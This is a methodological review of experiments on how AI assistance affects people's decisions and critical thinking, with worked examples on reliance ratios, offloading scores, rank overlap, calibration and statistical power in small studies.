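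In these terms, the carry-over that Drosos and colleagues feared would be a positive skilling effect of provocations. It would spoil a within-subjects comparison, but it would be the best possible result for researchers who want tools to build a lasting skill. Their study couldn't detect it, because no participant worked with provocations and then without them. The study also couldn't show whether people stop reading provocations after a month.

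Most experiments do not test for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials that compared people with and without algorithmic help, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of the trials, or 19 per cent, examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or outlasted the assistance, although at least some people in every trial used the algorithm more than once. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, each making 28 decisions. An AI research tool searched for and screened the papers, and one of the researchers checked the data it extracted. She changed its answer about repeated exposure in 36 cases, so the count depends partly on her judgment.

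The usual designs can't recover all four effects. In the review, 124 trials put individual decision-makers into separate groups. This measures the global effect efficiently, but it can't separate that effect into its parts or show what happens when the AI is removed. Another 46 trials randomly mixed assisted and unassisted decisions for the same person, much as the bail trial did. In such a trial, the "unassisted" decisions come from someone who also uses the algorithm during the trial, and the "assisted" ones come from someone who has it only part of the time.

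The resulting error can make a trial understate an AI's long-run benefit. Suppose that constant use of an AI makes people agree with it in a further 20 per cent of cases, and that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. In a trial that shows its advice in half the cases, people get half the exposure, so agreement on the assisted cases rises by only 10 points. Each switch from disagreeing to agreeing gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 correct answers on average, so the trial understates the benefit by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. This follows from one of the simplified models that Wang and Baiocchi analyse, which they label automation bias. In that model, people become steadily less discriminating, but an employer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement because the AI is usually right.

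Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering when the assistance starts and ends. Some people always have the AI and some never do. The others either receive it or lose it at different points. At the fiftieth proposal, the researcher can then compare people who have just received the AI with those who have always had it, those who have just lost it and those who never had it.

The staggered design takes a lot of people. A trial with 28 decisions would need at least 56 participants to put one person in every group, and the median trial in the review had only 89. In a simulation with weak automation bias, the design needed about 3,700 decision-makers before its estimates of the global effect were closer to the truth, on the whole, than those from randomly mixed decisions. With strong automation bias, it needed about 175. Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering two plain groups when participants are scarce.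 Their definitions also assume a fixed algorithm that gives one recommendation per decision. A language model's output depends on what the user types, so the formulas don't carry over directly, though the same concerns apply.

### What the experiments add up to

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments and became a common reference point for whether people and AI work well together. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They yielded 370 effect sizes, which the researchers expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

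People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. It would be wrong to conclude from the second figure that people generally made the AI worse, since the better of the two was sometimes the person. Compared with AI alone, the combination came out 0.30 ahead, though the uncertainty was large enough to include zero. The results depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with:

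| Stronger when working alone | Combination against the stronger of the two |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 better |
| AI | 0.54 worse |

The type of task mattered too. In tasks where people chose between options or gave a number, which includes most shortlisting, the combination fell 0.27 short of the better performer. In tasks where they created something, it was 0.19 ahead, but this difference could have been due to chance.

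The gain over people alone also varied with study design, at 0.74 in within-subjects comparisons and 0.52 in between-subjects comparisons. Practice or carry-over could explain that gap, but so could differences in the studies' tasks and participants. There were also signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed AI helping people, which would inflate the 0.64.

Most of the systems in these experiments were not generative AI, and many would look primitive today. Berger, Burton and colleagues (December 2025) make a more lasting criticism in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and argued that the typical experiment gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants usually came for one session, had no practice round and made a median of 30 decisions. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants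 the right answer as they went along, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI developed.

The reanalysis again compared people working with AI against the better of the two alone, but split the results by whether participants received feedback. The combination was 0.12 ahead with feedback and 0.17 behind without it, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice. In those cases, the combination was 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can find out how reliable the AI is. If people can't check an explanation against the outcome, it may just make bad advice more persuasive.

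That is plausible, but no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, and the +0.30 is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero or negative. Berger and colleagues also argue that the existing experiments underestimate what people and AI can achieve together, which may be true for people who get regular feedback. For shortlisting, though, the experiments without feedback may be more realistic, because a recruiter rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a grant officer may wait years to see whether a project succeeded.

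More recent experiments with generative AI show much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and update the pooled figures. In October 2026 it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by a pooled effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, unlike in the 2024 analysis. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high.

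The figure of −0.35 is based on fewer effect sizes, because only 171 of the 1,955 came with a measurement of the AI working alone. Readers can tell from the other 91 per cent whether AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI.

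## How can critical and metacognitive thinking be measured?

Researchers can't observe an officer's thinking directly, so they infer it from what they can record. They can ask her about it, listen to her think aloud as she works, log what she does and decides, or compare her confidence with her results. On any of these measures, someone who has not thought critically can still score well.

### What people report about themselves

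Drosos and colleagues adapted their reflection questionnaire from *Development of a questionnaire to measure the level of reflective thinking* (2000). The education researcher David Kember and his collaborators tested the original on 303 students in a health science faculty. People rate 16 statements, grouped into four scales, from 1 (definitely disagree) to 5 (definitely agree). Habitual action means doing something automatically, and understanding means using what one knows without questioning it. Reflection means criticising one's assumptions about a problem, and critical reflection means testing the premises behind those assumptions. *A Multi-Study Exploration of Factors That Optimize Hardiness in Sport Coaches*, which uses the same questionnaire, classes habitual action and understanding as non-reflective.

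An average over all 16 answers is therefore hard to interpret. In this invented example, an officer who thinks hard and an officer on autopilot get the same score:

| Scale | Careful officer | Officer on autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual action | 1 | 5 |
| Understanding | 5 | 5 |
| Reflection | 5 | 3 |
| Critical reflection | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

Suppose provocations make the second officer work less automatically, so her score for habitual action falls from 5 to 3. Her average drops to 3.5, although she has become more thoughtful. This could explain the slightly lower average in the provocation group of the 24-person study. Reporting the four scales separately would avoid the problem, and there is also statistical support for doing so. In *The Role of the Reflective Thinking Scale for International Students in China*, an analysis of 482 students' answers to a 16-item scale, the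 strongest component accounted for only 30 per cent of the variation, and the four strongest together accounted for 68 per cent.

Another limitation is that Kember's statements refer to students' experience of their university courses, not to a single task, as *Applications of the reflective practice questionnaire in medical education* points out. The original study found the expected differences between undergraduates and postgraduates, but those groups are years of study apart. Many people also start by rating themselves near the top. In *Evaluation of the NFHS Online Captains Leadership Course*, student athletes gave themselves an average of 17.5 out of 20 for reflection, which leaves little room for a tool to raise the score.

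Newer questionnaires are about AI specifically. Cong-Lem, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and psychometric validation of a short-form critical thinking scale*, tested one on Vietnamese learners of English. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* presents a 13-item scale, developed in six studies with 1,341 people. The scale's three parts cover verifying what an AI system produces, wanting to know how such systems work, and reflecting on the wider consequences of using them.

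Some good evidence supports this scale. Scores had almost no correlation with a test of the wish to look good (r = 0.01, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so high scorers are probably not just trying to look good. But people can be mistaken about how much they check, and scores had no association with the Cognitive Reflection Task, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The researchers argue that those puzzles depend too much on numeracy and familiarity, so they built a test closer to everyday AI use.

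In that test, 191 people judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. Some statements came with a useful link, and others had a broken link, an irrelevant one or none. People who scored a point higher on the scale judged 6.9 percentage points more of the statements correctly, or less than one extra statement out of 12. The scale accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The relationship was clearest where the chatbot offered no usable evidence. The researchers conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, but high scorers may just have been more willing to commit to an answer. "Unsure" counted as wrong, while anyone who guessed would get about half of those statements right.

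The scale measures a lasting tendency, so it is poorly suited to detecting the effect of one session. It isn't perfectly stable either, since people's scores correlated at 0.65 when they answered again two weeks later. Researchers would do better to give it to everyone before an experiment, to see whether one group happened to contain more habitual checkers.

### A survey of 319 workers

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) asked people about particular tasks instead of general habits. It surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in themselves and in the AI, and whether the AI had changed the effort required for each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy.

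Participants reported critical thinking in 59 per cent of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely to when they were more confident in their own. The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69 on the log-odds scale, so each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60 per cent chance of reporting it, one more point would lower the chance to about 43 per cent.

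Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish that confidence in AI causes people to think less, and there are at least two other explanations for the link. An easy task, such as tidying up meeting minutes, may give people good reason both to trust the AI and not to think very hard. The analysis accounted for broad types of task but not for how difficult each task was. Thinking less could also keep people confident in the AI, because someone who never checks its work finds no mistakes in it.

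Every number in the survey is a self-report, so two answers can correlate just because of how a person tends to answer questions. Before the survey, participants read examples of critical thinking, including checking the tone of an email. The examples helped them understand the question, but a "yes" may refer to fairly light proofreading as a result.

The answers about effort are even harder to interpret. Participants said that AI reduced the effort of recalling information in 72 per cent of the relevant examples and the effort of evaluation in 55 per cent. Lee and colleagues give four possible explanations: participants did the same thinking with more support, handed the thinking to the AI, thought less, or confused the effort of the task with the effort of thinking critically about it. They found that some participants did confuse the two, often when they were happy with what the AI had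 written.

### Why harder thinking can lower the rating

People rate their thinking against their own idea of thorough thinking, and a good critique can change that idea. Suppose an officer believes there are ten issues worth considering in a pile of proposals, and she has considered eight. She gives herself 4 out of 5. In another condition, the AI's critiques lead her to consider twelve issues but also to realise that there are about twenty. She gives herself 3, even though she has considered 50% more issues.

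Confusion can have the same effect. Drosos and colleagues suggest that many of the changes they saw were counterintuitive and that people would be unlikely to recall them in a questionnaire. An officer who spends ten minutes puzzling over what "community reach" means may remember being confused but not that she was analysing a criterion.

Researchers can test whether seeing critiques changes the standard people use to judge their own thinking. They could give everyone the same short description of a stranger choosing grants and ask how carefully the stranger thought. If people who saw critiques rate the stranger lower than people who did not, they are probably applying a stricter standard to themselves too. Asking for things that other people can count also helps. Answers to "Which criteria did you change, and why?" depend less on the participant's standards than ratings of "I reflected carefully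 on the criteria".

### Listening to people think

Remarks made during the task don't depend on memory. Drosos and colleagues sorted such remarks by level of Bloom's taxonomy, which takes judgment. Suppose the officer says, "A youth club in a village can't reach many people, so this criterion is unfair to it." A coder could file the remark under analysis, because it relates the criterion to the size of the place, or under evaluation, because it judges the criterion. Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that many remarks belonged to several levels. Researchers who count remarks by level need a rule for these cases, such as always using the highest level.

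It also needs more than one coder, and their raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people sort 100 remarks into critical and uncritical. They agree that 10 are critical and 70 are not, and disagree about 20. They agree on 80 per cent, which sounds respectable. But if each of them calls 20 per cent of remarks critical, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

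kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement between the coders is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders agree mainly about what is uncritical, which is of less interest here than agreement about what is critical.

Drosos and colleagues used negotiated agreement, in which researchers discuss their differences until they settle them. They agreed on 14 of the 15 themes in their interviews and recordings and dropped the other. Negotiated agreement is a reasonable way to interpret a small set of conversations, but it can't show that someone outside the team would have coded them the same way. To count remarks and actions, two researchers developed the categories together, and one of them then coded all 24 recordings.

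Counts can also rise without any thinking. That tally counted reading a card's text aloud the same as commenting on it. Someone with a yellow box on the screen has more to read aloud, so a count of remarks may partly measure the amount of text.

Coders who know a participant's condition may find what they expect. When they work from video, as Drosos and colleagues did, they can tell the condition from the yellow boxes. A stricter method would be to remove every mention of a provocation from the transcripts and give them to people who don't know the hypothesis. Even then, a participant may reveal her condition by paraphrasing a provocation. Researchers can test for this by asking the coders to guess each participant's condition. If they guess right much more than half the time, the coding was not really blind.

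Speaking aloud may make people reflect, particularly if they have to explain their choices. An officer who would silently have accepted "number of partners" may notice a problem when she has to tell a researcher why she is keeping it. Both groups in the 24-person study thought aloud and explained their final lists, so doing so can't account for a difference between the groups. But it may have made any difference smaller by giving people without provocations another reason to stop and think. Researchers could test this by asking some participants in each condition to work in silence and comparing their decisions with those of the people who talked.

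Researchers can also assess reflection from writing instead of speech. Kember, Jones and colleagues (1999), in *Determining the level of reflective thinking from students' written journals*, proposed a scheme for coding students' journals because they found no widely accepted procedure. Language models can now do the coding. For the 13-item AI scale, the researchers had people write for five minutes about responsible AI, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 score the depth of each text. The two models agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), but models could agree because both score long, polished answers higher, so people still need to code a sample.

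The choice of measure also mattered in that exercise. The 13-item scale accounted for 9 per cent of the differences in how deeply people said they had reflected, but only 3 per cent of the differences in the depth that GPT-4o found in their texts. One likely reason is that the scale is itself a self-report, so people's self-image affects both their scale scores and their own ratings of how deeply they reflected.

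### Time, clicks and edits

Software can log how long people take, which documents they open, and what they click, edit or override. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory or self-image, but the same record can have different causes. Someone could spend ten minutes on a proposal because they read it closely, found the layout confusing or took a phone call. An edit could follow an hour's thought or be a word copied from the AI's advice. Someone who agrees with the AI after careful thought may make no edit.

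Logs are more informative when researchers know what a decision required. For example, an officer who rejects a proposal because of its budget, without opening the budget, has not checked her reason. If she opened the budget and the page that explains it, the log shows only that she could have checked. Drosos and colleagues suggest recording electrical activity in the brain to measure mental load, but this isn't a direct measure of critical thinking either, because a badly designed screen would also increase load.

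### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

When a task has a known correct answer, researchers can measure whether people rely on the AI at the right moments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that do this. In nearly all of them, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. The first choice, the advice and the final choice can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes.

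Suppose two officers, Ruth and Owen, check the youth fund's 100 old proposals for eligibility. As before, officers working alone get 70 right and the AI gets 85.

| First choice | AI advice | Final choice | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | 20 |
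| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 |

Both officers finish with 80 right answers, so a measure of accuracy can't tell them apart. Two ratios can:

relative AI reliance = wrong first choices corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first choices followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first choices kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first choices followed by wrong advice

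When the AI was right, Ruth corrected 16 of her 25 wrong choices, a score of 0.64. When it was wrong, she kept 4 of her 10 right choices, a score of 0.40. Owen scored 0.80 (20 of 25) and 0 (0 of 10), so he gained more than Ruth from good advice but never resisted bad advice.

The two ratios have to be read together. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 and 0, someone who never switches scores 0 and 1, and someone who switches in 70 per cent of disagreements without looking at the proposals again scores 0.7 and 0.3 on average. For anyone who switches blindly, the two scores add up to about 1. Ruth's add up to 1.04 and Owen's to 0.80, so neither shows any real ability to tell good advice from bad. They improved from 70 to 80 because the AI was right in 25 of their 35 disagreements with it.

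Older measures of overreliance count every wrong final choice that matches wrong advice. Ruth would have 11 and Owen 15. But each total includes five proposals that the officer had already got wrong before seeing the advice, so the AI may have changed nothing in those cases. Raees and Papangelis note that about half the studies use this approach, and that the field has not settled on standard measures. They also warn against using trust as a substitute, since people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

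These ratios have several weaknesses. They can rest on very few cases. Ruth's self-reliance score comes from ten proposals, and in an experiment with 30 decisions such a score might come from three. The ratios also require people to choose before seeing the advice, and committing to an answer may make them think more than they would at work. Comparing them with a group that sees the advice from the start would show how much difference this makes, at least to accuracy. Finally, 20 of the 22 studies tested laypeople, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew.

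For scores out of ten, researchers can use the weight of advice, which needs no ground truth:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (AI's score − first score)

If the officer first gives a proposal 6, the AI gives it 9 and she settles on 8, the weight is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, meaning she moved two thirds of the way to the AI's score. The weight does not show whether she should have moved at all.

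### How much of the work went to the AI

With a tool that suggests criteria, writes summaries and answers questions, there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person has handed over. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots and groups them into steps. For each step that involved AI, a language model estimates which steps an average person would have needed without it. The score is the share of steps saved:

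offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Here n is the number of steps the person took, and m is the estimated number without AI. If an officer completes a shortlist in 10 steps and would have needed an estimated 25 without AI, her score is (25 − 10) ÷ 25 = 0.6.

To test the measure, the researchers had 40 experienced software developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four (p = 0.018). Neither the share of AI-written code that people kept nor the mental load they reported differed significantly between the groups.

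The score depends on an estimate of the steps people would have taken without AI. Human judges found over 85 per cent of a sample of these steps plausible, but an average person's steps may differ from an expert's. More importantly, the score counts every step equally. An officer who has the AI copy fifteen budget totals into a table gets the same score as one who has it make fifteen judgments about local need, if both jobs save the same number of steps.

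Padmakumar and colleagues therefore also label what kind of work people hand over to the AI, and whether they reuse, adapt, question or reject the result. They also tested the developers' understanding with ten questions about how their own code worked. People with higher offloading scores generally understood less, but one group had fairly high scores and understood their code well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn. Shortlisting studies could similarly ask officers why the twelfth proposal ranked above the thirteenth, which an officer who has examined her shortlist should be able to explain.

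### What varied shortlists can tell

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) measures how similar two ranked lists are, with most weight on the top. It starts from the share of items the lists have in common at each depth. If one officer's top three proposals are A, B, C and another's are B, A, D, that share is 0 for the top one, 1 for the top two and 2/3 for the top three.

| Depth | First list so far | Second list so far | Share in common |
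|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | B, A | 1 |
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, D | 2/3 |

RBO is a weighted average of these shares. The researcher chooses a number p between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the top of the list. For two endless lists, the formula is:

RBO = (1 − p) × (share at depth 1 + p × share at depth 2 + p² × share at depth 3 + …)

Real lists end, so a common solution is to assume that the last share would have continued. For lists of three items, this gives:

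RBO = (1 − p) × share at depth 1 + (1 − p) × p × share at depth 2 + p² × share at depth 3

With p = 0.9, the two officers' lists score 0.1 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.63. With p = 0.5, they score 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.42. The same lists get different scores, so RBO values from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same p.

Drosos and colleagues compared every pair of lists within each group of six people, which gives 15 scores per group. Each person's list appears in five of those scores, so one unusual list can lower a third of them. Because the scores overlap in this way, they contain much less information than 15 independent observations would.

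A low RBO is a good sign if it means that people have started using their own judgment again. But officers who chose proposals at random would also produce varied shortlists. Careful thought can also make lists more alike, for instance if everyone notices that the AI's top-ranked proposal has no staff budget and removes it. Lee and colleagues also call the diversity of people's output a flawed proxy for critical thinking. A useful check would be to ask each officer for her reasons on the proposals where two lists differ. If she can point to something in the proposal, the variety probably comes from judgment.

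### Knowing how likely one is to be right

Confidence ratings measure the monitoring side of metacognition. Suppose an officer checks the eligibility of five proposals and says how likely she is to be right about each one:

| Proposal | Confidence | Was she right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 70% | No |
| 4 | 60% | Yes |
| 5 | 50% | No |

Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. Her average confidence was 70 per cent and she was right 60 per cent of the time, so she was overconfident by 10 percentage points. With more decisions, researchers would compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, because an officer who is too sure about hard cases and not sure enough about easy ones can look well calibrated on average.

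Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. One way to measure it is to pair each right answer with each wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer had the higher confidence in every pair except proposal 4 against proposal 3, so her sensitivity is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and choosing her confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

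A colleague who makes the same five decisions and says "60 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated on average. But all his pairs are ties, which count as half, so his sensitivity is 0.5 and his ratings don't help him choose which proposals to recheck. Sensitivity is more useful than calibration for someone deciding how to spend an hour of checking.

AI help can change measured overconfidence and sensitivity without changing anyone's self-knowledge. If an officer always says she is 80 per cent sure, and the AI raises her accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, her overconfidence disappears. If the tool labels its own advice as "high confidence" or "low confidence", she can copy the labels, and her sensitivity will then match theirs. Sensitivity also tends to be higher when a set mixes very easy and very hard cases. Researchers therefore need to give both groups the same proposals and ask for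 confidence before the advice as well as after it.

The workers Lee and colleagues surveyed also rated their confidence, but nobody scored their work. The survey can relate confidence to reported thinking, but it can't show whether the confidence was justified.

Researchers can measure metacognitive control by comparing how often people revisit decisions they were unsure about with how often they revisit the others. If an officer reopens eight of the ten proposals she felt least sure about and only one of the ten she felt surest about, she is using her doubts to decide what to recheck. This comparison doesn't require right answers, so it suits shortlisting well.

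### Combining measures when there is no right answer

Raees and Papangelis point out that most reliance measures come from tasks with a fixed right answer, and that tasks involving generative AI often have none. But even when a shortlist has no right answer, some of the facts behind it are either true or false, so researchers can build some ground truth into the task. For example, they could change ten of the AI's statements about the proposals, by inventing a partner organisation or misstating a budget, and count how many each participant corrects. They would also have to count how many true statements each participant rejects, because someone who distrusts everything would catch all ten errors. If participants rate their confidence in a sample of the statements, researchers can use the same data to measure calibration and sensitivity. The false statements should resemble mistakes the tool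 really makes, and be few enough that participants don't start treating the session as a hunt for errors.

To measure whether participants question a bad criterion, and not only whether they catch a false budget figure, researchers could ask all of them to justify a few particular decisions in writing after the task. These would include the last proposal on the shortlist and the first one left off it. Coders who don't know which condition each participant was in would then judge whether each reason refers to evidence in the proposal and whether it considers an alternative. Most participants should do the task in silence, with a smaller group thinking aloud to help explain the results. Researchers could also check the logs to see whether participants had opened the passages they cite. A questionnaire before the task can show whether the groups were similar to start with, and one afterwards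 can show how the work felt, but researchers shouldn't use either to judge whether people thought critically.

The researchers should name their main measures in advance and say what they would conclude if the results conflicted. If critiques improve participants' reasons but don't help them correct more errors, the critiques may be helping people question criteria but not facts, or may just be supplying good phrases. To tell which, the coders could compare each reason with the text on the participant's screen. An objection that appears on none of the cards is much stronger evidence of critical thinking, because the participant had to think of it herself.

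## What can a study with a dozen people per group show?

An experiment with 12 people in each group can reliably detect only very large effects. Drosos and colleagues used groups of this size and found no significant difference on any of their main measures. That result would have been likely even if provocations had a moderate effect. When small studies do find a significant difference, their estimates of its size tend to be too large. But a dozen people can be enough to show that a reaction exists and to suggest why it happens.

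### How power works

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. It depends on the size of the effect, how much participants vary regardless of the effect, how many take part, and the threshold for significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, and aim for a power of 80 per cent.

Suppose critiques lead the youth fund's officers to question 1.6 more AI suggestions than they otherwise would. The number they question also varies from officer to officer, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 suggestions. Dividing 1.6 by 2 gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8, which is large by convention.

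With 12 officers in each group, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/12) = 0.82 suggestions, which is roughly how far apart chance alone would push the two averages. To be significant, the observed difference has to exceed 2.07 standard errors, or 1.7 suggestions. The true difference of 1.6 is just below that, so the study will miss it slightly more than half the time. Its power is 0.47, the figure Drosos and colleagues give for a large effect in their study.

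They also report that a study with 12 people per group has 80 per cent power only for an effect of about 1.2 or larger. With an effect of 1.2, a randomly chosen person who saw provocations would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 80 per cent of the time. It would be surprising if the provocations, a couple of sentences in a yellow box, had so large an effect.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed for 80 per cent power:

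people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 15.7 comes from the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold and 80 per cent power. For d = 0.45, the formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.2025 = 77.5, or about 78 people per group. An exact calculation adds about one person to each group, which matters only when groups are small.

| True effect (d) | Power with 12 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
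| 0.2 | 8% | about 393 |
| 0.45 | 18% | about 78 |
| 0.8 | 47% | about 26 |
| 1.2 | 80% | about 12 |

Drosos and colleagues say that even 26 people per group would have made the study prohibitively costly and complex. With 78 per group, they would have had to run and analyse 234 hours of 90-minute sessions. That is a good reason to run a small study, but a small study is still less likely to detect effects.

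### What a difference of 0.45 could mean

The observed effect sizes were 0.45 and 0.49 for the two reflection questionnaires and 0.49 for trust. Drosos and colleagues call these moderate effects that their study was too small to detect. But an observed effect is only an estimate, and with 24 people it is a very rough one. The standard error of an observed d of 0.45 is:

√(2/12 + 0.45² ÷ 48) = 0.41

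The 95 per cent interval is therefore 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.41, or about −0.4 to 1.3. (If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.) The data are compatible with a very large effect, no effect, or a modest effect in the opposite direction.

This makes 0.45 a poor basis for planning the next study. If the true effect is 0.2, a follow-up with 78 people per group will probably miss it, because detecting an effect that small takes about 393 per group. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Small preliminary studies are better at revealing practical problems, such as a questionnaire that people struggle to relate to the task. *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026) notes that other fields have formal definitions and reporting checklists for them, while researchers in human-computer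 interaction rarely say what they are for.

### Why significant results are often exaggerated

With 12 people per group, an observed effect size (d) has to exceed 2.07 × √(2/12), or about 0.85, to be significant. If the true effect is 0.45, a study can reach that threshold only if chance nearly doubles its estimate. This would happen in about 18 per cent of such studies, and their estimates would average about 1.1. Anyone who read only the significant results would think the effect was more than twice its real size.

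Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Small samples are noisy, and noise can push an estimate over the significance threshold. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* therefore treats it as a fallacy to assume that a result must be especially strong if it reached significance despite a small sample.

When true effects are small, significant results from small samples can greatly exaggerate them. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* compared small subsamples of a large collection of brain recordings with the full dataset. With samples of 30, average power was about 10 per cent, and 98.6 per cent of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full data.

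Small studies can also find an effect in the wrong direction. In an analysis of brain injuries, *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* found that 5 per cent of all results from samples of 30 were in the wrong direction. With 12 people per group and a true effect of 0.45 standard deviations, the observed difference would be in the wrong direction about 14 per cent of the time, though such a result would hardly ever be statistically significant.

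### Would a larger study have found a benefit?

Both reflection scores were lower in the group that saw provocations. These scores give no reason to think a larger sample would have confirmed a benefit, though the authors' comments on low power could leave that impression. The reported effect sizes have no plus or minus sign, so it is easy to overlook that the 0.45 and 0.49 for reflection count against provocations.

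The signed interval for the first questionnaire runs from about −1.3 to 0.4. A small benefit is still possible, but a moderate one would be hard to reconcile with the data. If provocations raised the score by 0.45, a study of this size would find a deficit of 0.45 or more only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. If they lowered it by 0.45, a study with 78 people per group would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant reduction.

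Low power explains why the differences were not significant, but it gives no reason to expect the true effect to be positive. The paper's other explanations, weak measures and differences between people, should be judged the same way.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) shows that unreliable measures shrink the observed differences between groups. In the simplest case, the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, where 1 means no random error. With a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.8 would appear as 0.57, and researchers would need about twice as many people to detect it. However, random error doesn't, on average, turn a benefit into a loss.

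A measure that is wrong in a consistent direction can give lower scores to people who thought harder. This could have happened if the first questionnaire gave credit for not having to think, or if provocations raised people's standards for their own thinking. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading score.

On the second questionnaire, the group averages were 3.70 and 3.83, a difference of 0.13. The averages for the item about whether the AI could be wrong differed by a full point, which contributes 1 ÷ 14 = 0.07 to that difference. More than half of the apparent decline in reflection may therefore come from how people understood the word "wrong".

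Differences between people are a plausible explanation too. The researchers did not balance the groups for how critically people generally think. With two groups of 12, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations in that habit, nearly as large as the effects they observed. The comparison group may have contained more reflective people, or equally possibly fewer, in which case the true effect of provocations would be worse than it looked.

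### Four significant answers out of 42

Drosos and colleagues compared the groups on 42 items: 16 from the first reflection questionnaire, 14 from the second and 12 about trust. If provocations made no difference to any answer, a 5 per cent threshold would still produce 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 significant items on average. Four items were significant. If the items were independent, chance would produce four or more about 16 per cent of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because a sceptical participant will give similar answers to related questions, so false positives tend to occur together.

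The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 42 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 42 = 0.0012. The four p-values were 0.003, 0.023, 0.039 and 0.045, so none is below the corrected threshold.

Whether the result is statistically significant depends on which tests are grouped together, though. If the trust questionnaire is treated separately, its threshold is 0.05 ÷ 12 = 0.0042, and "the system provides security" passes. Researchers should choose the grouping before they see the data. Even if the result is real, it shows that provocations made people feel more secure, which is not clearly good for critical thinking.

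The item about the AI being wrong fails under either approach, since its p-value of 0.039 is well above 0.05 ÷ 14 = 0.0036. Drosos and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares each of the 12 people in one group with each of the 12 in the other, for 144 pairs. The person with provocations gave the higher rating in 27 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. If there were no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50 per cent. The gap is large and a new study should check it, but it is weak evidence by itself.

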